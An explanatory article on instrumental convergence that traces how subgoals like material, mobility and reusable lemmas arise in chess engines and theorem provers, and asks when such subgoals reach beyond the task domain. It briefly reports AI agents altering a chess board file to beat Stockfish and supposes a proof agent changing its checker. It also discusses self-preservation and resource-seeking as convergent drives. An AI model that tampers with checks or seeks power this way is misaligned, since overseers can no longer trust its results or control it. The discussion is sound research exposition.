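# When the subgoals of a game or proof system extend beyond its domain

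## Goals, subgoals and the boundary of a domain

Chess programs tend to keep their pieces, which help them win games. Automated theorem provers, which search for formal proofs, tend to build up lemmas, which are intermediate results that help them finish later proofs. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence make a similar-looking claim on a much larger scale, called the instrumental convergence thesis. They argue that agents with almost any goal would find it useful to stay in operation and to acquire money, computing power and other resources in the wider world.

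*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) recounts an old thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an agent with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the prime numbers. Minsky suggested that such an agent might rationally turn the whole planet into computing hardware. Some existing provers collect lemmas, but none takes over planets. People disagree about whether these two behaviors are the same phenomenon at different scales.

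### Final goals and instrumental subgoals

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, because someone built or trained it to. An instrumental subgoal is something the system pursues because it helps reach the final goal. For a chess program, winning is the final goal and gaining material is an instrumental subgoal.

Confusing subgoals with final goals causes practical problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto suggest rewarding a chess program with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They warn against adding a reward for captures, because the program might then treat taking pieces as a final goal and learn to do it even when it loses the game as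 a result.

"Pursue" here does not imply feelings or a separate urge for each subgoal. Arbital's article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of air travel: everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and explaining this doesn't require a separate drive to buy tickets. Similarly, a program that always plays the move most likely to lead to checkmate will often look as if it wants to protect its pawns, but it will give one up when that improves its chances.

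The same article adds that a subgoal must be better than the available alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. You could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket, but buying it is a poor plan if someone else sells one for $400. Likewise, winning a pawn is not a useful subgoal in a position where a direct attack on the king works better.

### What "convergent" ranges over

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom built on work by Stephen Omohundro, who had argued in 2008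 that even a chess-playing robot would have such subgoals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will in fact pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank given a safe chance, because Thorstad also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. In chess, the first claim comes closer to implying the second, because a program that counts only wins has no competing value to weigh against an extra rook. Whether it goes after the rook depends mostly on how well it searches.

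In Bostrom's wording, a subgoal can be convergent because it helps with many different final goals, or because it helps in many different situations under a single final goal. The difference matters a good deal for games and proofs.

The first range is useful when we don't know an agent's final goals. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we could predict some of an agent's instrumental goals even if we knew nothing about its final ones. We do know that a chess program's final goal is to win. The position on the board varies, though, and extra material helps in most positions, so keeping material is primarily a case of convergence over situations.

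Some different goals share subgoals on the board as well. An extra queen helps a player who wants to win, to draw, or only to survive another fifty moves, but not one who wants to be checkmated as fast as possible. Turner and colleagues give the example of an Atari game, where avoiding virtual death serves both an agent trained to complete the game and one trained to satisfy a measure of curiosity.

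In proof search, whether a reusable lemma is convergent over situations or over goals depends on how the final goal is defined. If the final goal is to prove whatever statement comes in, each new theorem is a new situation, and the lemma is convergent over situations. If each theorem instead counts as its own final goal, the same lemma is convergent over goals. It therefore helps to say which range is meant.

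Later writers have often kept the range of goals but dropped the range of situations. Among the restatements Thorstad collects, those by Bales and colleagues and by Ngo and Bales do this. Turner and colleagues also mention only a range of objectives in their own definition of a "convergently instrumental" action. The omission matters because what an agent is able to do is part of its situation, and most of Bostrom's own exceptions depend on the agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge, and an agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that doing so isn't worth the effort. A chess program that can only output moves may be another exception, and the reason might be its circumstances rather than its goal.

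A domain here is the set of states and rules in which a task is defined, such as chess positions and legal moves, or formal statements and permitted proof steps. Convergence is in-domain when the subgoals are states of the domain, such as an extra rook or a proved lemma. It is out-of-domain when the subgoals are in the wider world, such as more computing power or avoiding shutdown.

### A model of choice with three states

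Much of the formal work on these questions uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step of an MDP, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to state *s′* with transition probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and receives a numerical reward. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward over the whole run. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a chessboard does not meet this requirement, because it does not show whether the king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

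Take a toy chess game with three states, Level, Ahead and Over. A win earns 1 and everything else earns 0. In Level there are two possible actions:

- Attack the king at once. The game goes to Over, with a 40% chance of a win.
- Capture a rook. This leads to Ahead with probability 0.8, and otherwise goes wrong and loses the game.

In Ahead, the only action is to attack, which wins 90% of the time. Attacking immediately from Level is worth 0.4, while capturing the rook first is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best plan is therefore to try to capture the rook, although the capture itself earns nothing. If the immediate attack had a 75% chance of success, the best plan would be to attack without trying to capture the rook. An instrumental subgoal in an MDP is simply a state worth reaching because of where it leads.

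The toy game has no state called "running on a faster processor" and none called "switched off", so no calculation inside the model can favour the first or avoid the second. But whoever writes the model chooses its states. In Sutton and Barto's example, a robot collects empty cans, and its two states are a high and a low battery. Recharging earns no reward, yet it can be the best action at low charge because a flat battery loses the robot three points. This domain includes the robot's own energy supply from the start.

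Sutton and Barto say that the modeller chooses the line between agent and environment by selecting the states, actions and rewards. The line marks the limit of what the agent controls absolutely, which may be much less than what it knows about. Sutton and Barto also place the computation of the reward outside the agent's control, because that computation defines the task. This assumption is safe for a program that only sends moves to a referee, but it needs checking if the program can open the file in which the referee stores the board.

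### Three different limits

It is natural to say that a chess program is harmless because it is "limited", but the word can mean at least three things.

One kind of boundary is a limit on outputs. A system's action space is the set of outputs it can choose from, and it is bounded when that set is fixed and limited. Designers draw this boundary by hand. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, which document an interface for Atari games, list the joystick actions by number. The list also contains the console's reset switch, with a note that most interfaces ignore it. The switch would do something if used, but their designers have left it out of the game.

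Another limit applies to the goal. A final goal concerns only the domain if nothing outside the domain affects how well the system has done. For example, if a chess system's final goal is checkmate, only the position on the board determines whether it has succeeded. The last limit is on time or computing power, which restricts how much a system can work out before it must act.

A chess system can have restricted outputs, a goal confined to chess, or limited time and computing power without having the other two. Suppose one program can output only legal moves, but has all the hardware and time it can use and the final goal of attracting the largest possible audience to a live stream. It might prefer a wild sacrifice to a sound defence. A second agent might care only whether White gives checkmate on one particular board, but operate a computer with an internet connection and have no deadline.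 Bostrom holds that such an agent could still have reason to gather resources far from the board. A third might be able to run any command, but have only three minutes on an old laptop to pursue its goal of raising its owner's income from chess.

So one of these limits cannot be used to support an argument that rests on another. The limit on computing power differs from the others because it can have the opposite effect from the one people expect. A program gains from extra hardware only if it has less computing power than it could use.

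### From a move searcher to an agent with a computer

Three kinds of system span the range between an ordinary chess program and the agents that the thesis is about.

Case A is the move searcher, a program that only compares legal moves or proof steps and outputs one. The *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006), a protocol for communication between chess engines and the programs that display the board, shows how little a move searcher has to do. The engine starts calculating only when it receives the command "go", and must answer every "go" with exactly one "bestmove". The operator can set in advance how many plies (a ply is one move by one side) or positions to search. The theorem-proving version receives an unfinished proof, scores a fixed number of permitted next steps, and returns the highest-scoring one.

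Case B, the budgeted searcher, is a move searcher that also decides how much time or computing power to use. Under the same protocol, the operator can send only the milliseconds left on each player's clock and let the engine allocate its own time. One engine can fit both cases. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200627-0806* records a 2020 change to Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, that lets an operator combine the two kinds of instruction, so that the engine manages its own time but stops at a set depth. The theorem-proving version has, say, an hour for one theorem and must choose between continuing the main proof and spending ten minutes on a lemma that might shorten it.

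Case B already includes saving time as a subgoal, even though saved time is not a position on the board. Time saved on an easy move, like a spare rook, helps later in most games. The MDP can include this subgoal, since Sutton and Barto allow purely computational actions, such as choosing what to think about. But the budgeted searcher can use only the time and memory it is given. In the chess protocol, the engine may report the range of memory sizes it can handle, but the operator's program sets the actual size, and no command lets the engine add time to the clock.

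Case C is the computer-using agent, a general model that gets a game or proof task and a working computer. In the chess version, someone tells the model to beat a strong engine and gives it a command line, where it can submit moves but also read files and run other programs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cites a report that AI agents set to play Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour. In the theorem-proving version, the model must produce a proof that a checking program accepts. It can write search scripts, start long jobs, or look for a way to change the checker.

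All three systems can have the same final goal, such as winning a game or finishing a proof, but several things change together between A and C. The outputs grow from a short list of moves to anything a computer can do. The system's knowledge also grows. Arbital treats this as essential because a program will not find "acquire more computing power" a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more with more resources. Arbital allows one other route, in which programmers add computing power, results improve, and training reinforces whatever behaviour preceded the improvement. The tasks may also differ in whether extra resources would affect the result. Comparing A with C alone therefore cannot show which of these changes are needed for subgoals in the wider world to appear.

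## Subgoals that recur inside chess and other games

With unlimited time and memory, a chess program could search every line of play to the end of the game and choose a winning move. It would still usually keep its rooks, because giving one away tends to turn a won game into a lost one, but it would never have to count them. Real programs have to stop searching long before the end, so they need another way to tell good positions from bad ones.

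In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how long a machine would take to choose a move by searching every possible game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one of these continuations every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

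Some games can be played perfectly without subgoals. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows whether the player to move is winning. A program can use this calculation to find a move that leaves its opponent in a losing position, if there is one, so it doesn't need a subgoal like being a rook ahead in chess. Every chess position is also won, drawn or lost in principle, and Shannon remarked that for a player who never makes mistakes, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. But nobody knows a short calculation that shows which of the three a chess position is.

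### Shannon's substitute for winning

Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by features that tend to go with winning. The example in the paper scores a position from White's side:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for king, queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn. D, S and I count doubled pawns (two on one file), backward pawns (stuck behind their neighbours) and isolated pawns (with no neighbours), all of which are weaknesses. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has.

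Suppose White has 35 legal moves, Black has 25, and everything else is equal. White's ten extra moves are worth 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as an extra pawn. If White is also a pawn down and Black has one doubled pawn, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = +0.5, so White's position still scores better. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and said such principles have only statistical validity.

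The program applies the formula at the end of a short search. For each of its moves, it scores the position after every possible reply, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best worst case. If three moves have worst cases of +1, −7 and −6, it plays the one worth +1. The search should stop only at quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is briefly a queen ahead, and the formula would score that lead as if it were lasting.

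Shannon's formula gives checkmate a value of 200, more than all the other terms combined, so the final goal and its subgoals are part of the same sum and differ only in size. Within the reach of its search, the program treats material purely as a means, and will sacrifice a queen if the search finds checkmate or a larger gain of material at the end of the line. Beyond that reach, it relies on the formula alone. If a queen sacrifice forces mate in five moves but the program looks only three moves ahead, it counts the position as nine points down and rejects the winning move. The result resembles the failure that Sutton and Barto warn about, where a program takes pieces even if doing so loses the game, although the cause here is a short search rather than a badly chosen reward.

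### Whether mobility wins games or only accompanies winning

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, checked the mobility term against master games. In 78 games that ended in a win by move 40, the average number of legal moves rose as the players brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The winners had more legal moves than the losers, and the gap grew as the games went on.

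Slater thought mobility would be a better guide than material for most of a game, because material gains come late. Either player had won material by move 20 in only 98 of 350 master games. To compare the two, Slater scored each type of position by White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. Positions where White was a pawn ahead at move 20 scored +0.27. In 380 games where neither side had won material by then, the score roughly followed the line 0.086 + 1.658M, where M is White's advantage in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1. A mobility advantage of 0.1 therefore corresponded to a score of about 0.25, nearly as much as the extra pawn.

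Mobility was less successful at forecasting single games. Random guessing would earn 89 error points per hundred games on Slater's scale. Ranking the games by mobility at move 20 reduced this to 63, and adding material reduced it to 55. Hartmann later analysed 60,177 positions from grandmaster games and reports that the various definitions of mobility correlate highly with one another, so the exact way of counting it probably matters little.

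MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing responded to these figures in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Alan Turing accepted that mobility is a useful sign of who is ahead, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximize it. He compared that inference to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that the way to get ahead is to send a lot of shirts to the wash. Slater replied that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage. This timing suggests that mobility may help a player win, but it doesn't settle the matter, since well-placed pieces could produce both the extra moves and the later win.

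In the same discussion, the statistician I. J. Good agreed with Turing that mobility alone leaves out tactics. Good also suggested that a machine should track its remaining time and examine only the most forcing moves when time runs short. Because such a machine would have limited time to search, saving time would also be useful to it.

### What self-taught programs found

Shannon and Slater took their subgoals from human chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, so it can be used to check whether people had simply passed their habits on to machines.

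Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated what pieces were worth in its games. They took 10,000 fast games and fitted a simple formula that predicted the result from nothing but the difference in the number of each piece. They then trained AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of rules and did the same again. These are some of their values, in pawns:

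| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Forcing stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The classical values are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that Shannon used. In the last two rows every other piece has a lower value, largely because the pawn, which serves as the unit, is stronger. The order from pawn to queen is the same under all ten sets of rules. So having more and stronger pieces remains a subgoal even when the rules change quite a lot, though the rates at which a player should exchange pieces change.

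McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied when these subgoals appear during AlphaZero's million training steps. They scored concepts such as material, mobility and king safety with an older version of the engine Stockfish, then measured how well a weighted combination of the scores predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 steps. Mobility, threats and king safety followed from 32,000, and the piece values settled near the conventional ones after 128,000.

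The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between these versions before seeing the measurements. In his view, the 16,000-step version lost games because it misjudged exchanges of material. The 32,000-step version judged material well but could underestimate the long-term sacrifices that the 64,000-step version made against it. AlphaZero seems to have learned the value of material before it learned when to sacrifice it.

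This evidence has two weaknesses. McGrath and colleagues chose their concepts from a human-built engine, so they could find only concepts that people already had. Also, a concept that predicts the network's output may play no part in producing it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) addresses the first weakness by extracting from AlphaZero concepts that do not appear in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied these concepts through puzzles.

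Engines have become much stronger since then. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), the strongest is Stockfish 18, which evaluates millions of positions per second with a neural network. The network replaces Shannon's handwritten sum, but the program still searches a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches.

Recent work also allows a more direct answer to Turing's objection, at least for material. A piece count might predict victory even if the pieces themselves don't contribute to it. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) took 533,540 positions from grandmaster games, removed the pieces other than kings one at a time, and recorded how much Stockfish 17's evaluation changed. Removing a piece typically made the evaluation worse for the side that lost it, so the pieces do contribute to winning, at least by the engine's judgement.

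The sizes of the values were less familiar. A knight was worth 3.29 pawns and a bishop 3.54, but a rook was worth only 3.77 and a queen 5.14. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their scores to the chances of a win, draw or loss. A player who has already lost a knight is probably losing, so each further loss changes the forecast less. Shannon's formula gives every queen nine points, however many the player already has.

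A piece's value also depends on the position around it. A network that Tang and colleagues trained on their data valued one black bishop at 4.5 pawns when White's pawns blocked its diagonal. It valued another, on the same square in a different game, at 9.5 pawns when the bishop was helping an attack.

Knowing how to use such advantages may carry over less well than the advantages themselves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network that plays without search at a rating of 2750, which few human players reach. Its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions but move in the same ways, so an extra rook is still an advantage.

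This research shows more about how engines evaluate positions than about whether they plan long-term. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that most examined how players assess positions and choose moves, while much less work addressed explicit planning.

### When the goal changes

The goal has hardly varied so far, so the evidence is about whether the same subgoals recur across different situations. Testing whether they recur across different goals requires changing what counts as winning.

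Tomašev and colleagues tested a chess variant that changes the goal slightly but leaves every legal move as it was. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. In the variant, stalemate is a win for the other side. Extra material remained an advantage, but rooks and queens lost some value relative to pawns, perhaps because a single extra pawn can now win endings that it could only draw before. The figures aren't enough to confirm this explanation, since a ban on castling, which doesn't change the goal, also lowered the rook's value from 5.63 to 5.02.

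Keeping material works against the player in losing chess, where the aim is to get rid of all one's pieces, captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece. A program with Shannon's material weights would play towards defeat. Keeping material is thus a convergent subgoal across the positions of ordinary chess and across fairly similar goals, such as winning or drawing, but not across every goal one could set on a chessboard.

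Mobility may apply more widely. In losing chess, a player who must capture often has only one legal move, and the opponent can exploit this to force a series of captures, so having alternatives is valuable there too. Slater speculated that a difference in mobility might be the key to many other contests, "from draughts to war".

A general game player is a program that receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before it has to play, so its designers can't give it piece values in advance. It can still compute mobility, the number of legal moves available, from the rules alone, and designers of early general players used this as a default term in their evaluations. Mobility is very close to the final goal in draughts, where a player who cannot move loses. But in a game won by the first player to run out of moves, the same term would lead the program to prefer the wrong positions.

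Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of open options in 2005 that doesn't refer to any goal. They called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions could carry into what the agent later observes:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later observation, I is the information that each gives about the other, and the maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions. If every action has a certain, fully visible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. White has 20 possible first moves in chess, which lead to 20 different positions, so White's one-move empowerment is log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. A player with only one legal move has an empowerment of log₂(1) = 0 bits.

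McGrath and colleagues also report a figure of 4.32 bits, but theirs measures how evenly an untrained AlphaZero network spreads its preferences over the 20 first moves. After training, the figure fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs, because the network had learned that most of those moves were not worth choosing. White's empowerment stayed the same, because it counts all available moves, including blunders.

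Empowerment also assigns no value to winning. Checkmate ends the game and the winner's options, so a player who cared only about empowerment would have a reason never to give checkmate. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, instead weighs options by the rewards an agent could obtain from them.

### Sacrifice, zugzwang and the idea of a separate drive

Even when the goal is to win an ordinary game, having more material or mobility doesn't always help. A player in zugzwang would be fine if it were the opponent's turn, but has to move, and every move makes the position worse. For example, White might have a king on e5 and a pawn on e4 against a lone black king on e7. The game is a draw if White is to move, but if Black is to move, all five of Black's legal moves lose.

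Black lacks the option to do nothing. Shannon showed that if players could pass, White could always get at least a draw from the starting position, because either White has a winning first move, or White passes and leaves Black with the mirror image of a position that has no winning move. More choice never hurts a perfect player who is free to ignore it, but the number of legal moves is a cruder measure of choice, and having more of them can be worthless.

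Sacrifices are the more common exception. When Tomašev and colleagues allowed players to capture their own pieces, AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games. Most of the captured pieces were pawns in the way of something more useful. About 1% were queens, which shows that AlphaZero did not treat queens as valuable in themselves. It mostly captured them in positions it was already winning, where the loss made no difference and its training did not reward a quick finish.

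A chess program can look protective of its pawns without having a separate drive to protect them. Arbital adds that a human watching a modern engine could not detect such a drive, because seeing that the engine guards its pawns more than winning requires would mean knowing how to find better moves than the engine does.

Evidence from inside an engine is more mixed. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned the same way as AlphaZero. Its network suggests moves, and a search then examines them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network without the search and identified the move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. In a test set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of these "forgotten" puzzles involved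 a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles that the network solved.

Sandmann and colleagues then collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In 68% of them the network had replaced the right answer with a quiet move, although its estimate of the winning chances favoured the right answer in 97%. The late layers gave more weight to the safety of the network's king and to reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the network to put less weight on those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

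This comes close to the separate drive that, according to Arbital, an engine doesn't need: a habit of playing safe that persists even where it loses the game. The training target did not favor the habit in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, the search put 93% of its weight on the right move on average. They infer that the network learned a habit that works well in ordinary games and carried it over to rare positions where it fails. Arbital's account allows for cases like this and gives the example of human curiosity, which evolved into a drive of its own although it was originally useful as a means to survival and reproduction.

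With enough search, the complete Leela engine found the forgotten sacrifices again, but it needed more search than it would have without the final layer's preference for safety. As in Shannon's design, the stand-ins for winning have the most influence when the search is shortest.

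## Reusable lemmas in proof search

A lemma stays true after the proof it was made for, so a theorem prover can accumulate lemmas and cite them in later proofs. By contrast, a chess program that wins a rook keeps that advantage only until the game ends. The usefulness of accumulated lemmas depends on how often later proofs need them, and researchers have found very different results for different systems.

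### How a lemma shortens a proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light, is a program that checks formal proofs step by step. A small core called the kernel does the checking, so a reader need not trust the person or machine that wrote the proof, as long as the kernel has no errors.

In Lean, a lemma is a statement with a name and a checked proof. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) describes how Lean compiles every proof into a fully explicit expression. Earlier results appear in that expression only by name, so a proof hundreds of lines long takes up one word in a later proof that uses it. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts 351,397 definitions, theorems and other entries in Mathlib, the main Lean library, and 9.3 million links from entries to the ones they use, or about 27 per entry.

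*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a lemma is missing, a language model must prove the fact itself instead of citing it, which turns one step into a long derivation and leaves more room for mistakes. Human experts have the same trouble. When the mathematician Terence Tao led a project to formalize a proof in Lean, the interesting parts went fairly quickly and the "technical obvious steps" took longest.

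The savings multiply when lemmas cite other lemmas. Suppose a first lemma uses some basic fact twice, a second lemma uses the first twice, and so on up to a tenth. The ten proofs contain 20 citations in total. If every cited lemma were written out in full instead, the tenth proof alone would contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the basic fact.

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia et al., 2026) measured this effect in Mathlib by replacing each name with what it stands for until only Lean's basic terms remained. A typical entry is 50 to 120 tokens long however many layers of names it builds on, but its expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest expansion, of a statement in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Because a lemma is written out in full every time it occurs, this figure measures how much the names abbreviate, not the length of the shortest proof without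 them.

### When a lemma pays for itself

Suppose that proving a lemma takes 10 units of computing time and each use saves 3. Three uses save 9 units, 1 less than the proof took, and four uses save 12, 2 more than it took. In general, a lemma that takes *c* units to prove and saves *s* units per use reduces total computing time once it has been used more than *c*/*s* times.

A prover with a limited search budget and a single theorem to prove should skip a lemma it would use only once, unless it cannot finish the proof any other way, because proving the lemma may waste time. If the prover has a long series of related theorems to prove, the lemma is a convergent subgoal, and the prover should prove it first.

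Keeping a lemma also adds ongoing work, because the prover has to check whether it fits each new theorem. If each check takes half a unit of work and the lemma fits one theorem in five, then over five theorems the lemma saves 3 units and the checks take 2.5, a net saving of half a unit. The prover now needs 100 theorems to recover the original 10 units, instead of the 20 it would need if checking took no work. A library full of rarely used lemmas can easily add more work than it saves.

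### Mining human proofs for lemmas

Before language models wrote proofs, researchers looked for useful lemmas in proofs that people had already written. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) looked for unnamed statements worth naming in the core library of HOL Light and in Flyspeck, a large project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. When HOL Light replays the Flyspeck proofs, it makes about 1.7 billion elementary inferences, each of which proves a small statement, but people had named only 23,323 theorems.

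Their simplest measure of a lemma's quality was

quality = U × D / S

D counts the paths from the lemma back to axioms or named results, which estimates how hard the lemma would be to prove again. U counts the paths forward to named theorems that depend on it. S is the number of symbols in the statement. A lemma with U = 6, D = 20 and S = 12 scores 10. Another of the same size with U = 30 and D = 2 scores only 5, because a prover could easily derive it again. After choosing the best lemma, the program recalculates all the scores, since naming one lemma makes its neighbours less valuable.

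Counting both uses and dependencies worked better than counting either alone. On 1,954 HOL Light theorems, automated provers solved 58.8% with lemmas this formula chose, compared with 49.4% when it counted only uses and 46.5% when it counted only dependencies. Kaliszyk and Urban also tried PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which rates a lemma highly if important results depend on it. On Flyspeck, the PageRank methods did slightly better than the formula and its variants.

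The benefit was much smaller in the strictest test. When the program could pick lemmas from anywhere in the HOL Light library, the best combination of methods solved 76.5% of the theorems, compared with 63.1% for earlier methods without new lemmas. But some of those lemmas came from the human proof of the theorem the provers were attempting. In the strictest test, which covered every tenth theorem, the program could use only proofs from earlier in the library, and the success rate rose from 61.7% to 64.8%.

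Adding more lemmas helped only up to a point. On a sample of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, the provers solved 28.8% with no extra lemmas and 36.8% with 60,000 of them. With all million or so candidates, they solved 21.0%, fewer than with none. The extra lemmas burdened the search as in the example above, but on a much larger scale.

Kaliszyk and Urban also estimated the value of guessing a good lemma in advance. They let the provers use statements from the middle of a theorem's own human-written proof, but only if the provers could first prove those statements from named theorems. This raised the success rate of their best method from 54.5% to 61.4%, though the provers did not have to come up with the statements themselves.

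### A pool of lemmas for one problem

Language models can make such guesses. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean system from ByteDance that writes lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. For the hardest problems, it first proposes about 5,000 conjectures, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one and adds those it proves to a pool, which holds thousands of facts after several days. The system ranks these facts by relevance, proof length and how often attempts to prove them succeeded, then gives the model the top few hundred for the main proof. Lemmas that the model rarely managed to prove were often crucial.

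Seed-Prover and a separate geometry program solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of them after the deadline. Three of the five solutions needed the lemma pool.

Each pool of lemmas serves only one problem, but a lemma can be used many times because the system makes many attempts at the same theorem and all of them can draw on the pool. Most of the thousands of lemmas probably never appear in the final proof, but that hardly matters if the system could not have found the proof without the few that do. The lemmas' contribution to the success is harder to determine, because the setting that builds the pool also uses days of extra computing time.

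Seed-Prover's use of lemmas is also only weak evidence that provers learn to produce them on their own. Its training gave 1 for a successful proof and 0 for a failure, but also used a penalty to encourage the model to write lemmas first. The designers thus built the subgoal into the reward, as one might reward a chess program for captures.

### A library that its owner did not reuse

LEGO-Prover was an earlier attempt to reuse lemmas across problems. It turns informal proofs into formal Isabelle proofs, using two groups of processes. One group breaks an informal proof into steps, proposes lemmas that might help, retrieves similar lemmas from a shared library and writes the formal proof. The other group tries to prove the proposed lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. The LEGO-Prover paper reported record results and attributed them to the growing library.

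Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked LEGO-Prover's published logs. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the model during a final, successful attempt. Exactly one appeared word for word in the solutions of two problems. They then gave each problem its own library, so that problems could no longer share anything. On a small test of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

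In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) reran LEGO-Prover with newer models on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs copied a lemma from the library exactly. But no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two problems. The researchers also looked for looser borrowing by measuring how much of a lemma's text had to change before it matched part of a proof. Retrieved lemmas resembled the proof they were retrieved for more closely than other lemmas did, but they were no more likely to resemble two proofs, which suggests that they were too specific to help with a second problem.

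LEGO-Prover still seemed to beat Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method in which the model translates the informal proof directly, when both made the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved at equal attempts and at equal cost.

| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
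|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover's lead disappears once the simpler method gets the same budget. The o3-mini row covers only about two dozen problems, so its exact figures mean little, but the larger samples show a similar pattern. The test may also partly explain the missing reuse, because competition problems from many areas may share few useful lemmas beyond those already in standard libraries.

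Thorstad distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue, and LEGO-Prover shows that a system can pursue something that barely helps it. It collected thousands of lemmas because its designers had programmed it to, but the lemmas contributed almost nothing to its later proofs.

### Selecting lemmas for reuse

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of reusable lemmas by alternating between two stages. In the "wake" stage, it tries to prove about 100 training theorems from one area of mathematics and splits the difficult ones into smaller statements. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar statements, prompts a language model for a more general lemma that would cover each group, and keeps the lemmas it can prove. When the library is full, it removes the least-used lemmas. After five rounds, the library contains fewer than 100 lemmas, many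 of them textbook results such as Nesbitt's inequality (a/(b+c) + b/(c+a) + c/(a+b) ≥ 3/2 for positive a, b and c).

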